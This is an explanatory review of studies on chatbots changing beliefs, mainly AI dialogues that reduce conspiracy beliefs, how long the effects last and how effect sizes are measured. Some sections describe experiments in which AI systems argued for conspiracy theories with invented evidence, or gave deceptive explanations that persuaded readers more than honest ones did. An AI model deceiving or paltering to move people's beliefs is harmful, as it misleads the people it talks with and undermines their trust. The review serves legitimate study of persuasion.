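# Can truthful AI conversations change beliefs as strongly and lastingly as deceptive ones?

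## What counts as truthful persuasion, and how is a change of belief measured?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Psychologists have started using chatbots to study what makes people change their minds, because a chatbot can answer whatever a particular person writes. Researchers ask participants how strongly they believe a claim, let a chatbot argue with them for a few minutes, and then ask again.

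*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that a short, evidence-heavy conversation lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the drop lasted at least two months. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reported that misleading AI explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. These results seem to conflict, and how much they do depends a good deal on what each team meant by "honest" and "deceptive" and on how it scored answers given on a slider.

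### True statements and true conclusions

Truthful persuasion means trying to move someone toward an accurate belief using accurate statements. Deceptive persuasion means trying to move someone toward a false belief, using either false statements or true ones arranged misleadingly.

Paltering is using true statements to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) opens with Bill Clinton's 1998 television interview about Monica Lewinsky. Clinton told the interviewer, "There is not a sexual relationship," which was accurate because the relationship had ended months before. Many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

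Their other example is a recruiter who has only one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants her to think there are others. If the recruiter claims to have three other people they would happily hire, that is a lie. If Claire remarks that there must be plenty of good candidates and the recruiter keeps quiet, that is a lie by omission. If the recruiter truthfully mentions the hundred résumés and the ten interviews, that is paltering, and a fact-checker would find no error in it. In Rogers and colleagues' negotiation experiments, people who paltered thought it more ethical than lying, but the people they had misled judged the two about equally harshly once they found out.

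An argument's statements can therefore be true when its conclusion is false, or the other way round. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) calls the truth of the statements "local" and the truth of the conclusion "global". In its experiments, a chatbot argued either against a conspiracy theory (debunking) or for it (bunking). In the first experiment, both chatbots were allowed to invent evidence, and an automated fact-check rated about 12% of the debunking chatbot's claims as false. Lying to support a true conclusion fits neither of the definitions above, and it means that a fall in conspiracy belief does not by itself show that truthful persuasion caused it.

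Researchers also have to establish that a conspiracy theory is false, since some conspiracies are real. The 2026 team ran each participant's theory through the same fact-checking system, which classed 91% as false and 2% as true.

Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive if it tries to justify calling a true item false or a false item true, regardless of whether its individual statements are accurate. An earlier version of their paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the example of a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation labelled the headline false and noted that the organisation had made no such announcement. The deceptive one labelled it true and added details about a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

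The same version includes the trivia item that the black box in a plane is black. The researchers list this as true, and their "deceptive" explanation says that the box is bright orange so that it is easier to see after a crash. Flight recorders really are bright orange, so the labels are reversed. One error in a trivia item does not invalidate the experiment (the 2025 paper reports on news headlines), but whether an explanation is correctly labeled "honest" or "deceptive" depends on the accuracy of the researchers' answer key.

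"Honest" is a slightly odd word for truthful AI persuasion. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states what it believes. Checking honesty would require knowing what the system believes, and it isn't clear what that would mean, so the paper recommends checking the system's statements against the world. It defines an AI lie, without mentioning intent, as a false statement that benefits the speaker and has undergone little or no selection for truth. The experiments in effect follow this approach. Danry and colleagues got their explanations by having GPT-3, an older LLM, finish sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and what GPT-3 might have believed had no bearing on the label.

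Whether a speaker is open about their identity and aims is separate from whether their claims are true. Costello and colleagues told their participants in 2024 that they were talking to an AI. The 2026 team did not hide this either, and its consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, but participants in the bunking group learned only afterwards that the chatbot might have made things up. Danry and colleagues also waited until the end to reveal that some of the AI's feedback was deceptive.

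The persuasion does not seem to depend on people believing that they are talking to an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

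### The before-and-after experiment

Much of the later work follows the 2024 design. A participant describes, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believe and the evidence that persuades them. An LLM summarizes this in a short statement, and the participant gives it a first belief rating on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of participants in the 2024 study to discuss their theory with the chatbot, which had their written reasons and rating and was instructed to talk them out of the belief. The other 40% talked with it about a neutral topic. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same statement again. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers also contacted participants 10 days and two months later and repeated the question.

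Because people are assigned at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. The people given the neutral topic are the control group, and any change in their ratings would presumably have happened to everyone. Ratings do change even without persuasion. The 2024 team dropped people whose first rating fell below the midpoint, and some of those who stayed will have carelessly given too high a rating. Their second rating will tend to be lower. This is called regression to the mean, and without a control group it would look like successful debunking.

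The 2026 experiments have no such control group. Costello and colleagues left it out because beliefs in earlier control groups had barely changed, and they compared bunking with debunking directly. They also recruited differently, keeping only people who were unsure about their theory and first rated it between 25 and 75. If committed believers had got the debunking and committed sceptics the bunking, any difference in the results might have come from the people rather than the arguments. Undecided people can sensibly get either, and they have room on the slider to move in both directions, whereas someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up. Because of this selection, the experiments don't show what bunking does to a firm sceptic.

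Danry and colleagues had 589 participants each rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants read one message from the AI about each headline and could then revise their rating, but they did not converse with the AI. About half got only a verdict of true or false, and the others got a verdict with an explanation. Everyone saw a mix of honest and deceptive messages. The reported effect of explanations is therefore a difference between two groups that had both heard from the AI.

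### Turning two ratings into a result

Suppose someone's belief rating falls from 80 to 64, a drop of 16 points, or 20%. If the control group's ratings fell by 1 point over the same period, the conversation's effect is 15 points, a little under 19% of the starting value. Readers should check whether the control group's change has already been subtracted from a figure like "20%". Percentages also depend heavily on the starting point, because the same 16-point drop from 40 would be 40%.

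Points don't help when one experiment uses a 0–100 slider and another a five-point scale. For that, researchers divide by how spread out the ratings are. The most common version is Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical rating is from the average, and "pooled" means combined across both groups. The 15-point effect above gives d = 1 if the standard deviation is 15 points, and d = 0.5 if it is 30. Hedges' g is nearly the same as d, with a small correction that matters mainly in small samples. A third variant, d_z, divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. It can be very large even when the change is tiny, if everyone changes by a similar amount. If everyone moved 2 to 4 points, with an average of 3, d_z would be at least 3.

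A standardised effect size divides the change in belief by the spread of ratings, so similar changes can produce different effect sizes. In the second 2024 experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 12.3 points more than the control did, and Costello and colleagues reported a d of 0.79. (These are the original figures. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with the overall reduction still at about 20%.) In the first 2026 experiment, debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points, but the reported g was 1.06, a third larger. This is probably because the 2026 participants all started out undecided, so their first ratings varied less. When two experiments use the same 0–100 slider, comparing points is usually safer than comparing standardised effects.

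The results on deception also depend heavily on whether a study measures signed or absolute change. For example, two readers might both rate a false headline 3 on the five-point scale, then read the same explanation, after which one moves to 2 and the other to 4. Signed change counts movement toward the truth as positive and movement away from it as negative, so the readers score +1 and −1 and the average is zero, which means no net gain in accuracy. Absolute change counts movement in either direction, so both readers score 1, the average is 1, and the explanation looks rather powerful.

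Danry and colleagues used absolute change to compare deceptive explanations with honest ones. The analysis plan they filed in advance (the preregistration) did not include this comparison. They analyzed direction separately, testing whether deceptive explanations raise belief in false headlines and lower belief in true ones.

Costello and colleagues used signed change in 2026, but they counted movement in the persuader's direction as positive. A bunking conversation that takes someone from 50 to 63 scores +13, even though that person is now 13 points further from the truth.

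All of these numbers are self-reported, usually within minutes, to researchers whose aim people may have guessed. People might move the slider just to be obliging, which psychologists call a demand effect. The 2026 team cites evidence that this is not a serious problem in online experiments. Even so, a rating measures only stated belief and doesn't show whether people will act on it.

### Why conspiracy theories

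Conspiracy theories became the test case because many psychologists expected facts not to persuade believers. In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) describe people turning to such theories to understand events, to feel safe and in control, or to think well of themselves and their group. Believers can also dismiss anyone who argues against a theory as part of the plot. In *Belief in conspiracy theories*, van Prooijen and Douglas (2018) attribute these beliefs to negative emotions rather than rational deliberation. If that is right, believers have a reason to keep their beliefs whatever the evidence, and argument is the wrong way to change their minds.

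The results of earlier attempts to change such beliefs looked consistent with this. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O’Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most interventions did not work. The best ones taught critical thinking or encouraged an analytical frame of mind. Counterarguments had mixed results and sometimes strengthened the belief. In one experiment in the review, rational counterarguments reduced belief by a small amount (d = 0.27 against a control group).

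But Douglas and colleagues found little sign that conspiracy beliefs satisfy the needs that draw people to them. In experiments, reading conspiracy theories left people feeling less in control. If the beliefs don't meet those needs, it is less clear why people would keep them when shown good evidence.

Costello and colleagues proposed in 2024 that earlier rebuttals failed because they were too generic. Believers often know their theory in great detail, and two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence, so a standard rebuttal misses what either finds convincing. A chatbot can answer the particular reasons a person gives, which is called tailoring. This allows a fairly clean test of whether people hold on to a belief because they need it. If they do, a well-informed, tailored rebuttal should fail like the others. If their belief ratings fall, the belief was open to evidence,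 although psychological needs might still explain why they adopted it.

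## What did the 2024 conspiracy experiments do and find?

Costello and colleagues ran two experiments, one in January 2024 and one in February and March, to test whether tailored rebuttals would work better than generic ones. The participants were Americans who take online surveys for pay. The paper reported a total of 2,190 conspiracy believers, which a correction in September 2026 reduced to 2,044. The paper's effect sizes come from the uncorrected data, so any of them may be slightly off.

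### Getting people to explain their own theory

At the start of the survey, participants wrote a few sentences about taking surveys, and an LLM scored the answers for coherence. The researchers wanted to keep out bots and people unwilling to write much, since the conversations depend on participants explaining themselves.

In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as that the Apollo landings took place in a Hollywood studio or that Coca-Cola deliberately introduced a worse recipe to increase demand for the old one. After an unrelated task, they described a theory they found "credible and compelling".

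The LLM was GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The researchers instructed it to summarize each description in one sentence, without judgement and in words that the person who wrote the description would agree with. People rated this sentence before and after the conversation, so the results depend on the summary being accurate. In the second experiment, 90.6% of people said it was, and the paper says the researchers excluded the rest.

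In the first experiment, 72.2% of people named a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it above the midpoint of the scale. Earlier estimates were that at most about half of Americans believe one, and the researchers suspected that their list of 15 theories had prompted some of these answers. In the second experiment, they dropped the list, described what conspiracy theories are, and asked whether participants found any compelling, instead of asking outright for one. This time 64.6% named one and rated it above the midpoint. The second survey also blocked pasting to make it harder for participants to submit answers written by an LLM.

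For the debate, the chatbot was given a short prompt to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory, using simple language and starting from the person's own reasoning. It had no web access. The prompt contained no instruction to be accurate, so whether these conversations count as truthful persuasion depends on what GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

The model's messages often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. People in the control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The chatbot also disagreed with participants in the cats-and-dogs conversations, which makes them a useful comparison. The three control topics gave similar results, and the researchers pooled them.

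### An alien in a Miami mall

Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories “exit the rabbit hole”* (2024) reproduces one of the conversations nearly in full. The participant believed that aliens had recently turned up at a Miami mall. The media had reported a fight among juveniles, but to the participant, every police officer in the city seemed to have come, and a video appeared to show an alien. The participant rated the AI's summary of this belief at 78.

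The chatbot first agreed that the police response sounded puzzling, then gave reasons to doubt that aliens had visited. It said that police often send many officers to a crowded place in case a situation gets worse. It also said that a video can be altered, and that a strange figure can be a reflection, a shadow or someone in a costume. It added that scientists all over the world would have taken an interest if aliens had visited. It ended by asking what the participant thought of these points.

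The participant, still unconvinced, objected that a photo showed a figure surrounded by police, yet the police had arrested nobody. They also asked why the place was so brightly lit. The chatbot replied that officers use bright lights to see what is going on and to discourage trouble, and that the figure might have been somebody they held briefly and let go. It also brought up Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is often the right one. The participant conceded that it was perhaps "just an overblown altercation". In the last round they said they were "pretty amazed" at having changed their mind, and their second rating was 12.

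A fall of 66 points is about four times the average, so this conversation was unusually effective. It is also a slightly odd example of persuasion by evidence, because the chatbot gave almost no facts about what happened in Miami. It offered an ordinary explanation for each thing that had seemed strange, usually with a "might" or a "could", so a fact-checker would find little to rate true or false.

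The Los Angeles Times' *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) describes three other conversations, in which the chatbot used more facts to address the reason each person gave. One participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the twin towers, because it isn't hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot replied that it can reach 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, at which steel gets too weak to hold up a building. Another participant thought Lee Harvey Oswald lacked the skill to shoot President Kennedy, and the chatbot explained that Oswald had been a Marine sharpshooter and fired from about 90 yards. A third believed that Princess Diana died so that Prince Charles could remarry, and the chatbot pointed out that he waited eight years to do so.

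### How far belief fell

The two experiments gave similar results, with a somewhat larger effect in the first.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting rating (debunking group) | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Fall after the debunking conversation | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference from control, in points | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
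| Cohen's d | 1.15 | 0.79 |

In both experiments, the average participant's belief fell from a little over 80 to roughly 65. That is a large change for an eight-minute conversation, but participants on average still leaned towards the theory.

The researchers also counted how many people ended up below 50, the midpoint of the scale. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group did, compared with 2.4% of the control group. MIT Sloan's press release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), said about one in four people had "disavowed" their theory. That's too strong, since the count includes people who moved from 55 to 45, which is still close to "uncertain". The paper describes these people as having become uncertain.

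Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who co-wrote one of the reviews that explain conspiracy beliefs by psychological needs, emphasised the three quarters of participants who kept their belief after a polite and knowledgeable chatbot had given them good rebuttals. He told the Los Angeles Times that "there is more resistance than there is open-mindedness". This is a fair description of the results, but earlier attempts to change such beliefs had achieved less. Costello and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of g = 0.16 for those attempts, a fraction of the effect they found.

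That comparison slightly favors the chatbot, because many of the earlier studies gave their arguments to randomly chosen people, most of whom presumably didn't believe the theory. Someone who starts at 20 on the belief scale has much less room to move down than someone who starts at 84. The earlier arguments might have shown larger effects if the researchers had tested them only on believers, though this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

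Participants rated an AI-written summary of their theory just after explaining the theory at length, which may also have affected their ratings. For 303 people in the first experiment, the theory they chose closely matched one of the 15 they had rated at the start of the survey, before giving their explanation. When Costello and colleagues used those ratings instead, they still found a drop of 12 points compared with the control group (d = 0.70), so the result doesn't depend on the AI-written summary.

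The researchers also tried a third sample, from a survey company whose respondents pay less attention. Of 901 people who entered, 211 passed the attention checks and 101 were left at the end. Their average rating fell by 11 points, from about 88. The researchers present this as a replication, but everyone in this sample got the debunking, so there was no control group. With such a high starting average, some of the fall may well have been regression to the mean. But ratings in the main experiments' control groups fell by only a point or two, which suggests that most of the 11-point fall was a real effect.

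The subject of the theory made little difference. The researchers used software to sort the theories into groups by content, the largest of which was about the Kennedy assassination. Belief fell significantly in all but one of the 12 groups big enough to analyse. Even for political theories, belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group, and belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by 11.8.

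### People who care a lot about their theory

If beliefs serve psychological needs, the people most invested in them should resist evidence the most. Costello and colleagues looked at this in a few ways, pooling the experiments where they could.

The size of the effect depended less on how strongly people believed the theory at the start than on how important they said it was to their understanding of the world. Among people who chose the highest level of importance, the conversation lowered belief by 5.8 points relative to the control (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), so there is probably an effect in this group, but it could be close to zero. Among people in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 theories on the list, the effect was 9.1 points.

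A second method gave more optimistic estimates. The researchers trained a machine-learning model, called a causal forest, to predict how much the conversation would change each kind of person's belief. The median prediction was 9.7 points for people who rated their theory "extremely important" and 15.4 for people in the top 5% for general conspiracy belief. But the model was fitted after the fact, and models of this type tend to pull predictions for unusual groups towards the average, so the direct estimates are probably a better guide for the most committed people.

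In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024), University of Kent psychologist Daniel Toribio-Flórez interpreted the effect as no more than 10% among people who hold stronger conspiracy beliefs, care more about their theory, or distrust AI or institutions. Someone whose belief falls from 95 to 85 has some doubts but still believes the theory. He concluded that anyone planning to use such chatbots with radicalised groups should expect less from them.

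Nobody in these experiments belonged to such a group, as far as the researchers know. They didn't recruit people who go to conspiracy events or organise around a theory, and they say it remains to be seen whether a chatbot would change those people's beliefs.

The result counts against the strong view that believers can't be persuaded by evidence, because even the people who cared most believed slightly less on average afterward. But Toribio-Flórez thinks the result doesn't refute the psychological-needs theories, since satisfying those needs might also reduce belief, and this study didn't test that.

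### Other theories and what people said they would do

The conversations also weakened belief in other conspiracy theories, which suggests that they did more than teach people a few facts about one event. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated the list of 15 theories again, and the researchers left out any that matched the theory under discussion. The average rating fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group.

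This is small, but most participants already doubted many of the 15 theories, and the average starting rating was under 40. The researchers therefore also looked only at theories that a given person had rated above the midpoint. Ratings of these fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and by 3.3 in the control group, where the drop is again regression to the mean. The debunking conversation thus lowered ratings by about 6 points more than the control, which is sizeable for theories that the chatbot had not set out to discuss.

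David Rand, a co-author, told the Los Angeles Times that the chatbot "was making people less generally conspiratorial". Ideally, it would reduce belief in false theories without reducing belief in true ones. The list also contained three conspiracies that really happened: the CIA's MK-Ultra programme, which tested drugs and brainwashing on unwitting people; Operation Northwoods, a 1962 Pentagon plan to stage attacks and blame Cuba; and the tobacco industry's cover-up of the harm from smoking. The researchers estimated that the conversation widened the gap between belief in true and false theories by 1.5 points, but with a p-value of 0.056, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So it isn't clear whether the spillover reflects better judgement or a more general scepticism.

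In the second experiment, participants reported what they intended to do. The debunking group was more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more willing by a similar amount to ignore or argue with people who believe it. They were slightly less willing to join a protest supporting the theory, but that difference could easily be chance, and hardly anyone had wanted to protest to begin with.

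The researchers also tried to measure behaviour directly. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asked the person to sign it. But for a participant who thought that the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition demanding more transparency about aliens, which any believer would sign. Crowd workers later judged 404 of the petitions, and only about half opposed the theory according to a majority of raters. The researchers dropped the measure, so the 2024 paper's evidence on behaviour is entirely about intentions.

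### When the conspiracy was real

The chatbot's instructions were the same whether the theory was false or true, so the study included a small, accidental test of how the conversations affected belief in true theories. In the second experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rated how plausible each theory was and put 1.2% in the most plausible category. All of these were real, such as MK-Ultra, the Gulf of Tonkin incident and the ECHELON surveillance network. Belief in them rose by an average of 6.5 points relative to the control.

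Rand interpreted this to mean that the chatbot was "essentially following facts" and couldn't simply make people believe anything. That may be right, but 1.2% of the sample is fewer than 20 people, and the confidence interval on the 6.5 points runs from −39 to +52, so this estimate alone is very weak evidence. The paper also reports that the effect on true conspiracies differed from the effect on the rest by 20.6 points, with a much narrower interval of 8 to 33. A difference is normally estimated less precisely than either of the two effects compared, so the two intervals probably come from different models, and the narrow one should be treated with some caution.

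The pattern across the whole range of theories is more convincing. Belief fell more when the theory was less plausible. It fell by 5.5 points for theories in the second most plausible category, a mix of true claims and harmless ones, which was not statistically significant. For the least plausible theories, about 30% of the total, it fell by 16.3 points. One explanation is that people respond to good evidence, and there is more good evidence against an implausible theory. Another is that GPT-4 Turbo argued less forcefully against claims that it had itself rated plausible. Either would make this chatbot safer than one that can talk people into anything, but the second depends on how this model behaves, not on how people respond to evidence.

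### Checking what the chatbot told people

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to check example conversations covering each of the 11 major types of theory. Of the 128 claims in these conversations, the fact-checker rated 127 true (99.2%), one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of the claims.

This is good evidence that the chatbot was mostly accurate, but it is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. The 128 claims came from a handful of debunking conversations that the researchers picked as representative, out of roughly 1,200. Even if the claims had been a random sample, finding no false ones among 128 would be compatible with up to about 2.3% of all claims being false. The uncertainty is larger than that because the sample wasn't random and claims in the same conversation aren't independent.

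The check also covered claims one at a time, so it would have missed paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. This matters less here because nearly all of the conclusions were true. Based on the fact-check, these conversations were close to purely truthful persuasion. But we can't tell from the 2024 experiments whether accuracy made them work, because no group had inaccurate conversations.

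### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, which is a notice that warns readers while the journal is still looking into a problem. It is not a retraction. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis code did not apply the rules for excluding participants in the way the paper described, and an error in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. Together these faults made it hard for others to reproduce some of the paper's exact numbers.

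Readers could have noticed some of this in the manuscript. According to the manuscript, 1,190 people began the first experiment. Subtracting all the listed exclusions leaves 753, but the manuscript reports 774. For the second experiment, it reports that the researchers removed people who thought the AI had summarised their theory wrongly, but the listed exclusions appear to give the reported 1,553 without removing them.

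Costello and colleagues told the journal that a corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. They released the corrected data on 29 September 2026. In these data, 748 people passed the screening in the first experiment (the paper had 774) and 1,346 in the second (the paper had 1,553). The main analyses use the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who gave a rating both before and after the conversation, about 7% fewer than the 2,190 reported in the paper's summary and most of the news coverage.

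The new files also track people who had attempted the survey more than once, and leave out some test records. The result on protests now comes only from the second of the second experiment's two waves, because the question was ambiguous in the first. The main calculations use ordinary standard errors instead of the version described in the paper, which is more reliable when the spread of the data is uneven. This affects the confidence intervals but not the estimates.

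The corrected summary still gives the main findings: a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained after two months, spillover to other theories, and a change in intentions. Removing 7% of the sample probably didn't change an effect this size much, since the original confidence intervals were far from zero. The smaller findings are less secure. For example, the effect among people who cared most about their theory was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval starting at 0.3, and might not stay significant after a change like this.

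The results so far all come from one team's data. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said that he and his students had reproduced them in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. New experiments are more reassuring than a reanalysis because mistakes in the original dataset can't carry over into them. Nyhan's remark to a reporter didn't include sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the existence of the effect more than the 20% figure. He also thought that journals should rerun a paper's analysis from its data and code before accepting it, which might have caught the problem two years earlier.

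## How long does the change last?

Costello and colleagues put "durably" in the title of their 2024 paper because belief had hardly risen again two months after the conversation. In the other follow-ups described here, typically only a third to a half of the initial effect remained after one to six weeks, though part of the difference comes from how each team calculated the remaining effect.

### The 2024 follow-ups

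Only the first experiment had follow-ups, so the two-month result is based on far fewer people than the study's total of 2,044. After 10 days, 631 people rated their theory again, and 565 did so after two months.

The debunking group's average rating 10 days later was within 0.7 points of its rating right after the conversation. At two months the difference was 0.03 points. The confidence intervals include changes of up to 2.7 points at 10 days and 2.3 at two months. The group's rating had first fallen by about 18 points, so it probably regained no more than about 15% of that drop.

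The smaller effect on other conspiracy theories also lasted. The debunking group's average rating of the 15 well-known theories initially fell 3.1 points and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. For the theories each person had believed at the start, the gap between the debunking and control groups was about 6 points on the day of the conversation and 5.3 points at two months (confidence interval 2.3 to 8.4).

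All of these figures predate the September 2026 correction, which did not overturn the two-month finding. In the correction, Costello and colleagues kept their original rules for whom to include in the persistence analysis. The 2024 paper's two-month count of 529 people seems to leave out 36 who returned then but had skipped the 10-day survey.

The paper's dropout rates are a bit confusing because they seem to be based on different samples. The rate of about 16% at 10 days fits the corrected sample of 748, while the rate of about 32% at two months fits the original sample of 774. Depending on how one counts, between a quarter and a third of participants were missing by the second follow-up.

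That matters if the people who dropped out differ from those who came back. Dropout rates were almost the same in the debunking and control groups, and within the debunking group, people who returned had started with about the same level of belief as people who didn't. This is reassuring, but people who had gone back to believing their theory may have been less willing to take another survey about it, and ratings from before the conversation can't show whether that happened.

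Costello and colleagues therefore tested the pessimistic assumption that everyone who failed to return had fully reverted to their starting belief. The effect was then 12.7 points (confidence interval 9.5 to 15.9), about three quarters of the original 16.8. They put the missing share at 14% of the sample, which is too low for the two-month survey. But even if 32% were missing and all of them had reverted, the effect would be roughly 16.8 × 0.68, or about 11 points. So dropout could have hidden some decay, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole result.

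### Antisemitic conspiracy theories after five weeks

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The team recontacted all 1,224 participants 35 to 44 days later, and 896 returned. The return rate did not appear to depend on which conversation a participant had had.

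They report that 49% of the effect remained and that the debunking group kept 80% of its drop in belief. Both numbers come from the same people, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the method.

The 80% comes from the debunking group's average belief, which started at 82.3, fell to 67.4 after the conversation, and was 70.3 at the follow-up about five weeks later. At that point, 12 points of the initial 14.9-point drop remained.

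The researchers got the 49% by measuring how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up. A coefficient of 1 would mean that people had kept all of their change, and 0 that they had kept none. The coefficient was 0.49, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.53.

Rabb and colleagues explain the discrepancy mostly by regression to the mean in the control group. People who had never discussed their theory with the chatbot also gave lower ratings a month later, so the gap between the groups shrank even though the debunked people's ratings had changed little since the conversation. The gap was 13.1 points at first, and the 49% that remained is 6.4 points. If the debunking group's ratings were still down 12 points, the control group's must have fallen by 5 or 6 points over the same weeks, which seems plausible for people selected for their high ratings.

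Another part of the decay may be noise. People don't place a slider very precisely, so some of the immediate change is random and won't show up later. This pushes the coefficient below 1 even if nobody changes their mind back. The 49% is therefore probably a cautious estimate, while the 80% is too high because it includes a decline that would have happened without the conversation.

The 2024 claim that the effect did not decay for the theory people discussed relies on the more generous measure, which compares the debunking group with itself over time. The comparable figure from the other study is 80%, so the two studies differ less than "undiminished" and "half" suggest.

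### Political opinions and written fact-checks

In the largest follow-up study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had chatbots argue for assigned positions on British political issues. One month after their first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. The immediate effect was about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, so 3 or 4 points were left after a month.

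Ordinary written fact-checks provide a benchmark without AI. Coppock and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election season, showing them misinformation and corrections and then surveying them again. Their article gave incorrect figures for how much of a fact-check's effect on factual beliefs remained, reporting 66% after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

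According to *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, the original figures came from an outdated version of the analysis. The corrected figure for one week is 48.9%. For more than two weeks it is 34.3%, with a confidence interval from −7% to 76%, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The article's main statistical support for the longer period came from a copying mistake in the code, which ran the model on the wrong survey wave.

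The 34.3% is also an average over different cases. The researchers followed six issues for more than two weeks. The effect of correcting one claim, that Donald Trump had said "Good" about separating children from their parents, barely faded. For the other five, the later effect was indistinguishable from zero, and two of those estimates were in the wrong direction. People may have forgotten a typical fact-check in this set within a few weeks.

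| Study | What people rated | Immediate effect | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | A conspiracy theory they believed | 16.8 points | 10 days and 2 months | Nearly all of the debunked group's drop (uncorrected data) |
| Rabb and colleagues | An antisemitic theory they believed | 13.1 points | 35–44 days | 49%, or 80% of the debunked group's drop |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | About 9 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
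| Coppock and colleagues, corrected | Factual claims about politics | About 10 points | 1 week | 48.9% |
| Coppock and colleagues, corrected | The same, for six issues | About 13 points | Over 2 weeks | 34.3%, not distinguishable from zero |

The immediate effects for the fact-checks are approximate, because they are worked out from other figures in the errata.

### Why might some changes last longer?

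An obvious explanation is that conspiracy theories are claims about facts, whereas political opinions also depend on values and loyalties. Someone who learns that Oswald was a trained marksman may have no reason to stop believing it, but someone whom a chatbot has nudged towards a tax policy may drift back once they are among people who vote the way they do.

The evidence that attitudes fade faster than factual beliefs is mixed. Fact-checks also address factual beliefs, yet they lost half of their effect in a week. The antisemitism experiment measured both a belief and an attitude in the same sample. Among people who had viewed Jews unfavorably, the conversation made their view more favorable, and 53% of that change remained at the follow-up, about the same as the 49% for the conspiracy belief. But this subgroup was small (266 people before dropout), the interval around the 53% ran from 39%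 to 69%, and a simpler comparison between the groups at the follow-up found no significant effect on the attitude. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that attitudes always fade faster.

Coppock and colleagues found that corrections changed people's feelings about the politicians and institutions involved by only 0.8 points, roughly a thirteenth of the change in factual belief. This is a reason to expect facts to have small effects on attitudes, but it doesn't show how long those effects last.

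Tailoring, which standard fact-checks lack, may also explain why the change lasts. If the conversation removes someone's reason for believing, they may have no reason to return to the belief. Costello and colleagues make a related argument from a theory of persuasion in which people change their minds more lastingly when they think carefully about the arguments (the "central route") than when they respond to superficial cues.

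Hackenburg and colleagues tested the immediate effect of tailoring on political persuasion and found it small. Giving the chatbot personal information, such as the participant's opinion and their reasons for it, or training it on such information, added only about 0.4 points on average. Tailoring might still do more to make changes last, or to change belief in conspiracy theories, where believers cite very varied evidence. In one of the antisemitic theories that Rabb and colleagues examined, 60% of the claims people gave in support came from only one participant each.

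The length of the exchange can't explain much of the difference between the AI studies, because the political conversations took 9 minutes on average, about as long as the 2024 ones, and had more turns. Length could matter more in the comparison with fact-checks. When the same model wrote a single 200-word message about politics, it moved people about 3 points less than a conversation did, so conversation makes the initial effect larger. It is unclear whether that additional effect fades at the same speed as the rest.

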